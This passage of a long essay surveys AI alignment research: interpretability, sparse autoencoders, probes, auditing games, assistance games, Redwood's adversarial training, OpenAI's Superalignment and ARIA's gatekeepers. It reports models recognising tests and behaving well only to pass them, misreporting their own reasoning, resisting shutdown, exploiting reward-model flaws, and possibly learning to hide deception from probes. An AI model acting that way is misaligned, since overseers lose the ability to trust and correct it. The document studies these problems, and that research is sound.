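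The network makes mistakes when more than one feature is active. With the first and second both at full strength, the neurons hold (0.5, 0.87), and the network reads back 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which gives the right features at half their strength. With all three active, the arrows cancel and it reads back zero for each. If each feature is independently active 1% of the time, only about one in a hundred of the inputs that contain any feature contains more than one, so the network can store an extra feature and make only occasional mistakes. When features are active most of the time, the mistakes are too common, and the network stores only the two most important features.

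Larger networks can do this on a far greater scale. A layer of *n* neurons can fit only *n* exactly perpendicular directions, but it can fit an enormous number of nearly perpendicular ones. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that nobody knew how much of the neat geometry would carry over to real networks.

Superposition makes it harder for an auditor to see how a model connects concepts. In Olah's example, anyone who saw a "female" neuron exciting a "nurse" neuron and suppressing a "doctor" neuron would suspect bias. A "wheel/female/tree" neuron exciting a "car/nurse/waterfall" neuron would be much harder to interpret.

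### Separating the features again

Anthropic first tried to train networks without superposition, and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains why the company abandoned this approach. In a simple example, a text always contains exactly one of four equally common clues, each clue determines the next word, and the network has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds to one clue, the network is certain a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron responds to two clues, the network always has to guess between two words, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though nothing is in superposition.

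So they left the network alone and tried to separate its features afterwards with a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network. It takes the activations *x* from one layer and describes them as a sum of directions:

*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d*ᵢ is the direction of a feature, and *f*ᵢ, which can't be negative, is how strongly that feature is active. There are more features than neurons. The researchers train the autoencoder to make this loss as small as possible:

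‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty, which raises the loss when many features are used at once. The number *λ* sets the balance between them.

The penalty lets the autoencoder identify the features. In the triangle, the activation (1, 0) could mean that the first feature is active with strength 1, but strengths of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5 give the same point and therefore the same reconstruction error. The penalty is *λ* for the first description and 2.5*λ* for the second, so training favors the first. With enough data, the autoencoder can also learn the directions themselves. Because features are rarely active together, most of the points lie along the three feature directions, and an autoencoder with any other three directions would usually need two features to describe a point that needs only one.

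Bricken and colleagues applied this to a tiny language model with one layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion sets of activations and looked closely at one with 4,096 features, most of which a person could interpret. Other researchers were developing the same method independently, and one of them, Hoagy Cunningham, soon joined Anthropic's team.

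In May 2024, Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues) showed that the method worked on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest autoencoder had 34 million features. According to the paper, these responded to the same idea in several languages and in pictures. The researchers could also strengthen a feature by adding more of its direction to the model's activations, which they call steering. When they did this with the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

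This was good evidence that the features affected what the model did, but not that the researchers had found most of them. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, which would make 34 million at most about 3% of the total. There was also no reliable way to measure success. Bricken and colleagues had looked for one for quite some time and found nothing satisfactory. A low reconstruction error shows that the autoencoder can describe the activations, but the network might be using different concepts from the ones the autoencoder found.

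### Tracing a single answer

Olah had set out to find more than features. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers published studies that traced how features combine to produce an answer. They trained a more readable substitute for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The substitute reproduces the output of the model's neurons using a small number of features at a time. For a given prompt, the researchers calculated how much each active feature contributed to later ones, then kept the strongest links.

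Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with "capital" to produce Austin. The researchers tested this by replacing the Texas features with California ones, and the model answered Sacramento. They also found that the model chose a rhyme before writing the line that led up to it.

One result suggests that a model can misreport its own reasoning. Claude added 36 and 59 by using one path to estimate the total and another to work out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the standard school method of carrying the one. It had apparently learned to do sums and to explain them separately, without being trained to mislead people about arithmetic.

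The researchers reported that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they mostly published cases where it had worked. A successful trace explains only one answer to one prompt, and only approximately, because the substitute doesn't reproduce the model exactly. The researchers had to find these circuits by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions. Success on a quarter of prompts is still impressive for a model that people actually used. But to rule out deception, a company needs to know what the model will do on prompts nobody has tried.

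### When simpler methods won

If sparse autoencoders find the concepts a model uses, they should make some practical task easier. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had spent much of 2024 on them, tested this. In a 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried using them to detect harmful requests to a chatbot.

The team's rival method was a linear probe, like those other researchers have used to look for lies. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds up the results, and compares the total with a threshold. The team thought a probe restricted to a few autoencoder features would do better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would have to rely on the meaning of a request rather than on accidental patterns in the examples.

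The probes were trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources. Some harmful prompts contained a jailbreak, text meant to trick the model into complying, and the test used jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Other prompts looked harmful but weren't. For instance, a prompt might quote a dangerous request and ask the model only to put it in capital letters.

The ordinary probes were almost perfect, even on the new prompts. A probe limited to one autoencoder feature could not learn the training examples. A probe with about 20 features learned them but did clearly worse on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap with the ordinary probes. The ordinary probes also got worse when the team gave them the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the real activations, which suggests that the autoencoder discarded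 information about harmful intent.

The autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether a prompt ended with a bracket. The team corrected this before the comparison, which may have helped the ordinary probes.

The pattern held on other tasks, which makes it less likely that the first was just a bad choice. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried several settings where they expected autoencoders to have an advantage, and simple methods did about as well. Two members of DeepMind's team co-wrote the paper, so this confirmation is not fully independent. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how the researchers, who had wanted the autoencoders to do better, repeatedly got promising early results that faded once they tried hard to find a strong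 alternative.

The sparsity penalty contributes to the problem. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "snake". It can reduce the penalty by having the "snake" feature also encode the first letter, so that the S feature stays inactive whenever "snake" appears. Researchers call this feature absorption. Somebody who looked only at examples where the S feature was active would see nothing wrong. Similarly, a feature that seemed to represent deception could fail to activate on one kind of lie.

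In February 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues reported a more basic failure in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They made artificial data from features they had chosen, so they knew what the autoencoders should find. The autoencoders recovered 9% of those features, although the method is supposed to work on exactly this kind of data. Real activations may be easier or harder to separate, and nobody can check because the true features of a language model are unknown.

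Smith and colleagues thought researchers had invested too much in autoencoders and decided to give them lower priority, but they did not conclude that autoencoders were useless.

### What auditors have done with it

Anthropic has tested its tools more realistically in what it calls an auditing game. In early 2025, one group trained a model to have a hidden objective and challenged others to identify it. The group trained the model on invented documents about flaws in the reward models used in RLHF, and taught it to exploit those flaws. One supposed flaw was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so the model might add chocolate to a recipe where it didn't belong.

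Three of the four teams discovered the objective. These three could examine the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model. Amodei reports that some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability. That is encouraging, because nobody had told them what to look for, and autoencoders seem to be better at suggesting ideas than at detecting something already known. But a simple search of the training data by meaning also worked well. The objective came from documents in that data, so a search could find its source, whereas a goal that a model developed by itself might leave nothing so easy to find.

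The best-known practical success came later that year, with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's usual alignment tests before release, the model's rate of bad behaviour had fallen to 0%. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, this was because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used steering to correct for this. They found a direction in the activations that represented awareness of being tested, and subtracted it while the tests ran:

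*h* ← *h* − *αv*

Here *h* is the model's activations, *v* is the direction, and *α* sets how much of *v* to remove. After this removal, the model behaved badly in roughly 8% of cases. Anthropic learned that its tests had stopped measuring what they were supposed to, which it could not have learned from the scores.

The true figure could be higher than 8%, because steering only partly suppressed the awareness. It could also be lower, because changing a model's activations may cause bad behaviour that would not otherwise have happened, and researchers find it hard to distinguish this from behaviour that steering reveals. The most effective steering vector came from a very simple method, using a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not improve on it after several years of work by the whole field.

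Anthropic still uses interpretability in its release tests. When it launched Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it reported trying newer methods to begin explaining why the model behaved as it did. These methods are useful for investigating a suspicion, but they fall well short of the "brain scan" Amodei wants, a routine check that would probably catch lying, power-seeking and many other faults. In 2025, he said Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

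### Understanding everything, or solving the next problem

By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's team had moved from trying to reverse engineer whole networks to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. A researcher starts with a problem that matters for making advanced AI safe, finds a task on today's models that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. In one project, the team investigated why a model resisted being shut down. It looked for the smallest change to the prompt that would stop the resistance, which doesn't require looking inside the network.

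The team gave several reasons. Models now do things worth investigating that earlier models did not, such as cheating on tasks or recognising that they are being tested. The team was disappointed with progress towards complete understanding, including its own. The autoencoders' errors were substantial and showed no sign of going away. When researchers disable one component of a network, later ones often make up for it, so an important part can look unimportant. Leading models also now reason at length and use tools over many steps, which makes their behaviour far more complicated than a single prediction of the next word.

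They also thought they had been measuring the wrong thing. For much of 2024 they had tried to improve the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity, but nobody knew how much a slightly smaller error mattered. They believed they had learned more from the comparisons with simple methods.

Neel Nanda, the team's leader, had himself once hoped for the ambitious version of interpretability, full reverse engineering. Robert Wiblin, introducing a podcast interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda now thinks it is probably dead. Nanda's team was more cautious in writing and called it one bet among several.

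Leo Gao, of OpenAI's interpretability team, replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that the ambitious approach was not dead. He compared practical methods to debugging a program by adding lines that print what it is doing, which gives you a little information at a time and may mislead you. The ambitious approach was more like using a proper debugger, which shows you what is going on and often that several of your assumptions were wrong. Like Ngo, he also wanted an understanding that would carry over to AI very unlike today's, or at least give some warning before a method failed.

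Gao's evidence was a new way of training small networks so that most of their weights are zero, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections. In 2022, researchers worked out how a small language model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500 channels, and the account left out the model's ordinary neurons. Gao's group could explain behaviour of similar complexity, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark, with about half a dozen channels and neurons. To check a circuit, they replaced everything outside it with its average value and confirmed that the model still behaved the same way.

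Gao acknowledged that the comparison with 2022 is not quite fair, because his group trained these networks to be easier to understand. He thought it plausible that researchers could extend the approach to existing models. But every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest test he could think of. The test is to describe each feature in words, predict from the description alone when the feature will be active, feed those predictions back into the network, and see whether the network still works. Gao took this as a reason for optimism, because a hard test that no method has passed gives researchers a way to tell when their methods improve.

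Someone who replied to him doubted that the aim made sense, because a capable model has absorbed more detail about the world than any person can hold in mind. Even answering one question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network affected the answer. If researchers settle for less, it is unclear how their aim differs from the pragmatic one. The critic still wanted people to pursue most of the same projects.

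The pragmatic side faces equally good objections. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* points out that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 essay, argues that if researchers always have to beat methods that ignore a network's internals, they will drop work that explains something in favor of whatever scores well. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* asks what larger plan the practical work belongs to, since complete understanding might one day guarantee that a model is honest, which steering cannot do.

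Companies might also make the practical tools less reliable by using them in training. If developers train a model until a probe stops detecting deception, the model may become honest, or it may learn to represent deception in a way the probe misses. *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* discussed this kind of pressure in 2021 and left open whether interpretability could ever withstand it. A full understanding of the network might hold up better, but this can't be tested yet because nobody has such an understanding.

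*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes a compromise in which researchers train AI systems to explain other networks and judge these explainers by how well they predict those networks' behaviour. This approach could work for large models, though ARC's worry about dishonest reporters also applies to the explainers.

So far the results favour DeepMind's team on what works now, and leave Gao's longer-term argument open. Olah's first two claims have held up in part. Networks contain many directions that people can interpret, and some circuits make sense when traced. Bricken and colleagues also found similar features in separately trained models, which is evidence for universality. But nobody has passed Olah's tests of full understanding on a language model that people use, and model size is only part of the reason. *AlgZoo*, a collection published in January 2026, included networks with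 fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody had yet explained.

### A larger field

The bet clearly succeeded in starting a field. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which listed what remained to be done, had authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several nonprofits and universities including MIT, Harvard and Northeastern. The subject suits academics because much of the work doesn't require a large computing budget. But growth is a poor measure of scientific progress. Smith and colleagues thought the rush into autoencoders had gone too far, and hundreds of people can work on a method for years before anybody compares it properly with a simple probe.

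Some interpretability researchers have started companies. The best known is Goodfire, which raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic, and another $150 million in February 2026. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues that companies need interpretability tools, using the example of an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter people extravagantly and encourage rash decisions. OpenAI learned how serious the problem was from users' complaints after release. Goodfire has also worked with the Arc Institute, a biology research centre, to study models trained on DNA, according to *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview on the website of the investor Sequoia Capital. Investors evidently expect people to pay for interpretability, but that could be because it improves products or helps biologists, even if it has little effect on whether advanced AI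 is safe.

Interpretability research may also make AI more capable. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a defence of the field from Stanford, lists cases where studying a network's internals led to better designs. In one case, studying the circuit that completes "Harry" with "Potter" helped researchers improve an alternative to the usual language model architecture. The paper counts this as a benefit, but a funder who supported the research to give alignment a lead over capabilities would have to count it as a drawback.

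## What happened to the less famous bets?

Agent foundations, debate and interpretability are famous partly because people argued about them for years, so they are a biased sample of what funders paid for. Other bets had similar budgets or bolder goals but get less attention. Researchers at Berkeley designed machines that would have a reason to accept correction. Redwood Research tried to train away every failure of one kind, OpenAI set out to solve alignment in four years, and a British government agency looked for mathematical guarantees. The Future of Life Institute's 37 grants of 2015 also help correct the bias, because the institute published the list before anyone knew how the projects would turn out.

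### Machines that are unsure what people want

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thought it was a mistake to give a machine a fixed objective to pursue as well as it could. He won one of the 2015 grants, and in 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI with about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy. The center's main idea is the assistance game, in which a person and a machine share the same reward but only the person knows what it is, so the machine has to work it out from what the person does.

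A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the goal once somebody has turned it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether uncertainty would change this. Their machine has a plan that is worth *U* to a person, but it doesn't know *U*. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off for a payoff of zero, or propose the plan and wait while the person decides whether to stop it. If the person always chooses correctly, the machine gains this much by waiting:

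Δ = *E*[max(*U*, 0)] − max(*E*[*U*], 0)

Suppose the machine estimates a 60% chance that the plan is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6, because the person will block the plan if it is bad. The machine therefore gains 4 by leaving its off switch alone, although nobody programmed it to obey. This argument requires the person's decision to carry information about whether the plan is good. If lightning hit the switch at random, the machine would have no reason to leave the switch alone.

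The gain from waiting shrinks as the machine becomes more confident. If it is 99.9% confident that the plan is good, waiting is worth 9.99 and acting is worth 9.98. If the person makes the wrong choice 5% of the time, the unsure machine should still wait, since waiting is worth 5.5 and acting is worth only 2. But the confident machine does better by disabling the switch, because waiting is now worth only about 9.49.

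Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a machine with no uncertainty has reason to defer only to a person who never makes mistakes. They did not think this was always bad, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. Critics at MIRI saw a deeper problem, which Yudkowsky called "fully updated deference". Once a machine has learned everything it can from people, it has no reason to defer to them. That would be harmless if it had learned the right thing, but people most need an off switch when a machine is confident and wrong.

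*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed how a single programming error could cause this. A machine can do a safe job worth 1, or a risky job worth 2 to some people and −50 to others. It doesn't know which kind of person it is working for. In one machine out of ten, a plus sign has replaced a minus sign, so the machine calculates that the risky job is worth 2 or 54. It is still uncertain which, but both are better than 1, so it ignores an order to shut down. If half of all people would lose 50, the error harms someone in 5% of cases, and the average loss across all cases is 2.5, more than the machine can ever gain.

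Programmers could force the machine to obey a shutdown order. In Carey's example, a person can then gain 0.9 on average by ordering the safe job and shutting down any machine that disobeys. But the faulty machine will avoid being in a position to receive the order if it can. Carey argued for designs in which shutdown depends on one small, verified part of the program, so that it would still work if the machine were otherwise mistaken about human values.

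Work on assistance games has continued on a modest scale. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that when people are imperfectly rational, a machine has a reason to leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want. Most earlier experiments had considered only a few possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) used the building game Minecraft, with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, and trained an assistant to help without being told what to build. The assistant and a program that imitated a human player together completed about 80% of each structure, with the assistant contributing about 27 percentage points.

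*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) deals with a different limit. Someone filling a kettle may want tea or coffee, and a machine that only watches can't be certain which, even if the person acts perfectly. The paper proposes that people choose actions that reveal their goal, and that the machine interpret those actions with that in mind.

No leading AI company has announced that it trains its released models this way. RLHF also relies on people's choices, but it usually trains the model to get the highest reward score, however uncertain that score is. This is close to the fixed objective that Russell warned about.

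### Training away every failure

Redwood Research's first large project tested whether developers could make a model fail so rarely that they could trust it with high stakes. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood about $20 million in 2021 and 2022 for its work as a whole. The team used injuries in fiction as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model continued short stories, and a second model, the classifier, rejected continuations in which somebody got hurt.

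Contractors then tried to write descriptions of injuries that the classifier would miss. Redwood added the successful ones to the training data and repeated the process, a method called adversarial training. It also built a tool that showed contractors which words to change to fool the classifier.

Even before adversarial training, the classifier had reduced the share of continuations with injuries on ordinary stories from about 2.4% to 0.003%, which was near the limit of what the team could measure. The contractors were a harder test, and after adversarial training they needed 26 minutes to find a failure with the tool, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20.

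Doubling the time is a real improvement, but Redwood had hoped that contractors would eventually find no failures. Somebody who can beat a safeguard in 44 minutes can beat it many times in a week, and an AI system could search much faster. Redwood later said publicly that its first announcement had sounded too positive. It has since turned to AI control, the study of how to get useful work from a model safely even if the model is trying to cause harm.

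### OpenAI's four-year plan

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. They aimed to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. They planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then run many copies of it. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over those four years.

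The team's best-known experiment dealt with the problem that debate also tries to solve. Nobody could yet test how well people supervise superhuman models, so the researchers, including Collin Burns, who had earlier developed CCS, used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained a model about as capable as GPT-2 on a task, had it label new examples, and trained GPT-4 on those labels, mistakes included. They then measured how much of the difference between the two models GPT-4 had recovered:

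share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is GPT-4's accuracy when trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90%, and the student scores 75%, then the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested how well GPT-4 could learn from labels produced by the weaker GPT-2. It measured how much of the gap between GPT-2's performance and that of GPT-4 trained on correct labels was recovered, so a model that only copied GPT-2 would score zero. On a set of standard language tasks, ordinary training on GPT-2's labels recovered about 25% of the gap, and also rewarding GPT-4 for keeping its own confident answers where it disagreed with the labels raised this to nearly 80%. Weak-to-strong generalisation worked much less well for the reward models used to train ChatGPT, where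 ordinary training recovered only about 10%. That is a serious weakness, since rewarding good behaviour is closer to what alignment needs than answering test questions.

The researchers gave two reasons the comparison might be too favourable. First, GPT-4 has little practice at predicting GPT-2's mistakes, but a model trained on human writing has seen many human mistakes and may find them easy to copy, which is the human simulator problem ARC described. Second, GPT-4 had already read plenty of correct human answers to questions like those in the tests, whereas nobody has written superhuman answers for a future model to learn from.

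OpenAI published these results in December 2023 and announced $10 million in grants for outside research on aligning superhuman AI, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Universities, nonprofits and individuals could apply for grants of $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students could apply for $150,000 fellowships.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI never gave the team the 20% it had promised. The grants programme showed that OpenAI was willing to spend money on alignment, but computing power was scarcer than money, and the team had to compete with the company's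 products for it.

Leike joined Anthropic, where he now leads the Alignment Science team, and the research continued there and elsewhere. The AI agents that Chen, Wen and Kirchner used to improve training methods in 2026 are a limited version of the automated researcher that Superalignment wanted to build. OpenAI set up a separate mission alignment team in September 2024 to promote its stated mission of benefiting humanity. It disbanded that team too, which had seven employees at the time, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

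### Guarantees from mathematics

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up to fund risky research, made the most ambitious attempt to make AI safe through proof. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, a software engineer often known as davidad. In his plan, an AI system would have to supply a proof that its proposed actions were safe, and a much simpler program, the gatekeeper, would check the proof before allowing them. The plan did not involve proving that the system had good intentions.

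The gatekeeper needs a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a precise statement of what counts as harm. It also needs a certificate, which can be hard to find but is much easier to check. Suppose an AI system runs an electricity grid. One kind of certificate is a function *V* that gives every state of the grid a danger score. The score is never negative, it is at least 1 in any blackout, and on average it never rises while the AI system is in charge. Then

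*P*(a blackout ever happens) ≤ *V*(the grid's state now)

If the score is now 0.001, the chance of a blackout is at most one in a thousand. A greater chance would pull the average future score above 0.001, and the certificate rules that out. The weak point is the model of the grid, because the proof doesn't cover storms if the model leaves them out.

Dalrymple also hoped that a convincing demonstration would help build agreement that companies should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers of this kind.

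ARIA changed course before the programme was halfway through. It had planned to pay a dedicated team to develop AI systems that could use its mathematical tools, but cancelled the competition to choose that team shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that ordinary commercial models would soon have most of the abilities he had wanted to pay for, and that ARIA would probably have chosen none of the applicants.

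The agency moved £18 million from that work to the tools themselves. It later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, events had disproved the original plan's assumption that the most dangerous AI might not become openly available. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became a technical adviser. In her revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has also become less likely.

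The programme now aims to let large numbers of AI agents write software and prove that it is correct. Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall for power grids and water systems as an early goal. This work could be very useful, particularly as AI makes cyberattacks easier. But it would protect people from faulty or vulnerable software, and the programme no longer tries to put every powerful AI system behind a gatekeeper. One earlier project interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply chain workers and built mathematical models of what they do, which is a long way from an AI system running a supply chain under a proven guarantee. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

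According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Dalrymple cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026, even if alignment research made no further progress. He had found current models better aligned than he expected, and he was optimistic about using weaker, aligned models to oversee stronger ones.

None of this drop came from mathematical guarantees, so it is little evidence of whether his programme was working. It may weaken the case for the original version, which he designed when he thought the danger was far greater. Others are more cautious. Leike told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because today's models aren't really superhuman, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood expects many methods to fail once they are.

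### What became of the 2015 grants

The largest of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants was $1.5 million for an AI policy centre run by the universities of Oxford and Cambridge. The University of Oxford expected the money to make its Future of Humanity Institute the world's largest research institute working on smarter-than-human AI (*Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research*, 2015). The institute closed in April 2024, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*. Four other 2015 grants paid for conferences and education.

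Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists the remaining 32 research projects alphabetically by researcher. Taking every third name, starting with the first, gives a sample of 11 that does not depend on which projects people remember.

Three of the 11, including Russell's, produced ideas that alignment researchers clearly took up. Paul Christiano proposed that AI systems should do what a human overseer would have chosen, which led towards amplification. Benja Fallenstein's project at MIRI covered the research on self-reference and cooperation that produced logical induction.

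In two more cases, the researcher mattered more to alignment than the project did. Ramana Kumar built software for studying how a program could trust a modified version of itself, and later joined DeepMind's safety researchers. Long Ouyang wanted to build programming tools that could infer what users meant from a few examples. He later joined OpenAI and was first author on the InstructGPT paper, probably the most influential outcome in the sample, although nobody would have predicted it from his proposal.

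The other six left little visible trace in alignment:

- Alex Aiken's project developed machine-learning software with proofs of correctness.
- Thomas Dietterich studied how AI systems could cope with situations their designers had not anticipated.
- Heather Roff worked on human control of autonomous weapons.
- Bas Steunebrink hoped to keep a self-improving machine benevolent by testing it as it gained experience.
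- Daniel Weld wanted to add ethical constraints to planning programs.
- Michael Wooldridge's team worked towards a code of ethics for AI researchers.

Some of these projects were useful in other ways. Dietterich's led to research on detecting unusual data, and Roff and Wooldridge never set out to solve alignment. In hindsight, Aiken's aim looks similar to ARIA's, though there is no obvious sign that it influenced ARIA's.

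So about a quarter of the 11 sampled projects left a visible trace through their ideas, and nearly half did if you also count what the researchers did next. With so few projects, the true shares could be quite different. Open Philanthropy, the second funder, reached a similar result in an early review, *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). Its staff picked out four of the 37 grants as especially likely to help the field grow and nine more as promising, about 35% in total. They did not name these grants, and they had not examined the projects in depth.

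The grants were also small. Many provided about $60,000 a year for three years, which Open Philanthropy noted was less than it would expect one graduate student to cost. An even smaller grant, outside the sample, gave AI Impacts $49,310. Together with another small grant, this paid for a part-time researcher (Grace 2015, *New funding for AI Impacts*). AI Impacts later ran widely cited surveys asking AI researchers when they expect human-level AI.

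### How the bets ended

| Ending | Bets |
|---|---|
| Finished | Redwood's injury classifier; the six 2015 projects with little trace in alignment; Kumar's software |
| Absorbed by laboratories | Superalignment's research on weak supervision and automated researchers; Christiano's work on oversight; Ouyang's interest in what users mean |
| Redirected | Safeguarded AI |
| Abandoned | OpenAI's four-year plan and its promise of computing power; ARIA's push for universal gatekeepers; MIRI's support for agent foundations |
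| Still going | Assistance games |

Some bets appear in more than one row because their parts had different outcomes. OpenAI gave up its plan, for instance, but Anthropic hired one of the people who had led it. "Finished" means only that the project ran its course. Redwood's is the only large bet here that stopped after a direct test of its main idea gave disappointing results. OpenAI dissolved its team before anyone could tell whether the plan would work, and ARIA cancelled its machine-learning research before choosing anyone to do it.

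## How did funders judge whether the bets were working?

Redwood could test its injury classifier by timing how long contractors needed to fool it. Most funders of speculative alignment research had no comparable measure, and they had to decide whether to renew a grant long before anyone could know if the research would help with much more capable AI. Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI's agent foundations research was probably the most detailed public attempt to judge a bet early.

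### The 2016 review of MIRI

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five noteworthy results from the previous 18 months. It wanted the selection to favour newer staff because a larger grant would mostly pay for new hires. Leaving out older work also made it less likely that Paul Christiano, one of the funder's advisers, would judge papers he had helped to write.

Four of the results were about logical uncertainty, or how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. The other was about how a computer system can reason reliably about programs like itself. Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, and two of them reviewed each paper in detail. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as outside reviewers.

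The fifth result, logical induction, got no outside review because MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked the funder to keep it confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, based their review on a presentation instead. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and why it might matter. Finally, the advisers and staff met for a day to compare their impressions.

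Most reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The main exception was a paper on self-reference by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. Its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. The advisers' discussion suggested the combined output was about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They thought a supervised student would do substantially better.

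Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that MIRI's agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. It was less sure about the agenda's potential, because some advisers thought versions of the research could be very valuable if done well. The advisers agreed most strongly that the work was unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

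One donor to MIRI, who knew many mathematics doctoral students at Oxford, called the comparison with a student "bemusingly unfair". The donor argued that it is easier to make quick progress in an established field than to find the right way to state a new problem, and that a solution may look easy once the problem is well stated. Steinhardt replied that he and other reviewers cared about that kind of work too. For example, one outside reviewer had asked why MIRI's definition of a good probability assignment was the right one, and had found no discussion of how much computing it would need.

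### Why Open Philanthropy paid anyway

The funder had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It decided against this because it had doubts about the research, but still gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. MIRI's budget at the time was about $2 million.

Open Philanthropy funded MIRI partly because it doubted its own judgement. MIRI had worked on these risks for years when few others did, and hardly anyone was clearly qualified to assess the results. Among the advisers, Christiano had thought about the subject the longest and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy also wanted to add researchers to a tiny field and valued having some who expected the standard approaches to fail.

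Other reasons concerned MIRI's past. It had written in depth about the problem of giving machines the right values as early as 2001, and the advisers generally agreed that it deserved some support for that. It had helped other researchers and organisations get started, so it might bring more unforeseen benefits. Its senior staff had also spent a lot of time on the review, though the funder said that this alone would not justify the full amount.

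Open Philanthropy thought one could argue for any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose $500,000 partly as a signal, because it expected to give similar amounts to strong, but not the very strongest, academic researchers. It expected to renew the grant a year later, but was unlikely to keep renewing it for more than two or three years without a stronger case that the research was valuable.

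### What an unimpressed reviewer can tell you

Before sending out the papers, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to predict the reviews. MIRI warned that unless reviewers had much more time to discuss the work, they would probably be unimpressed whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress.

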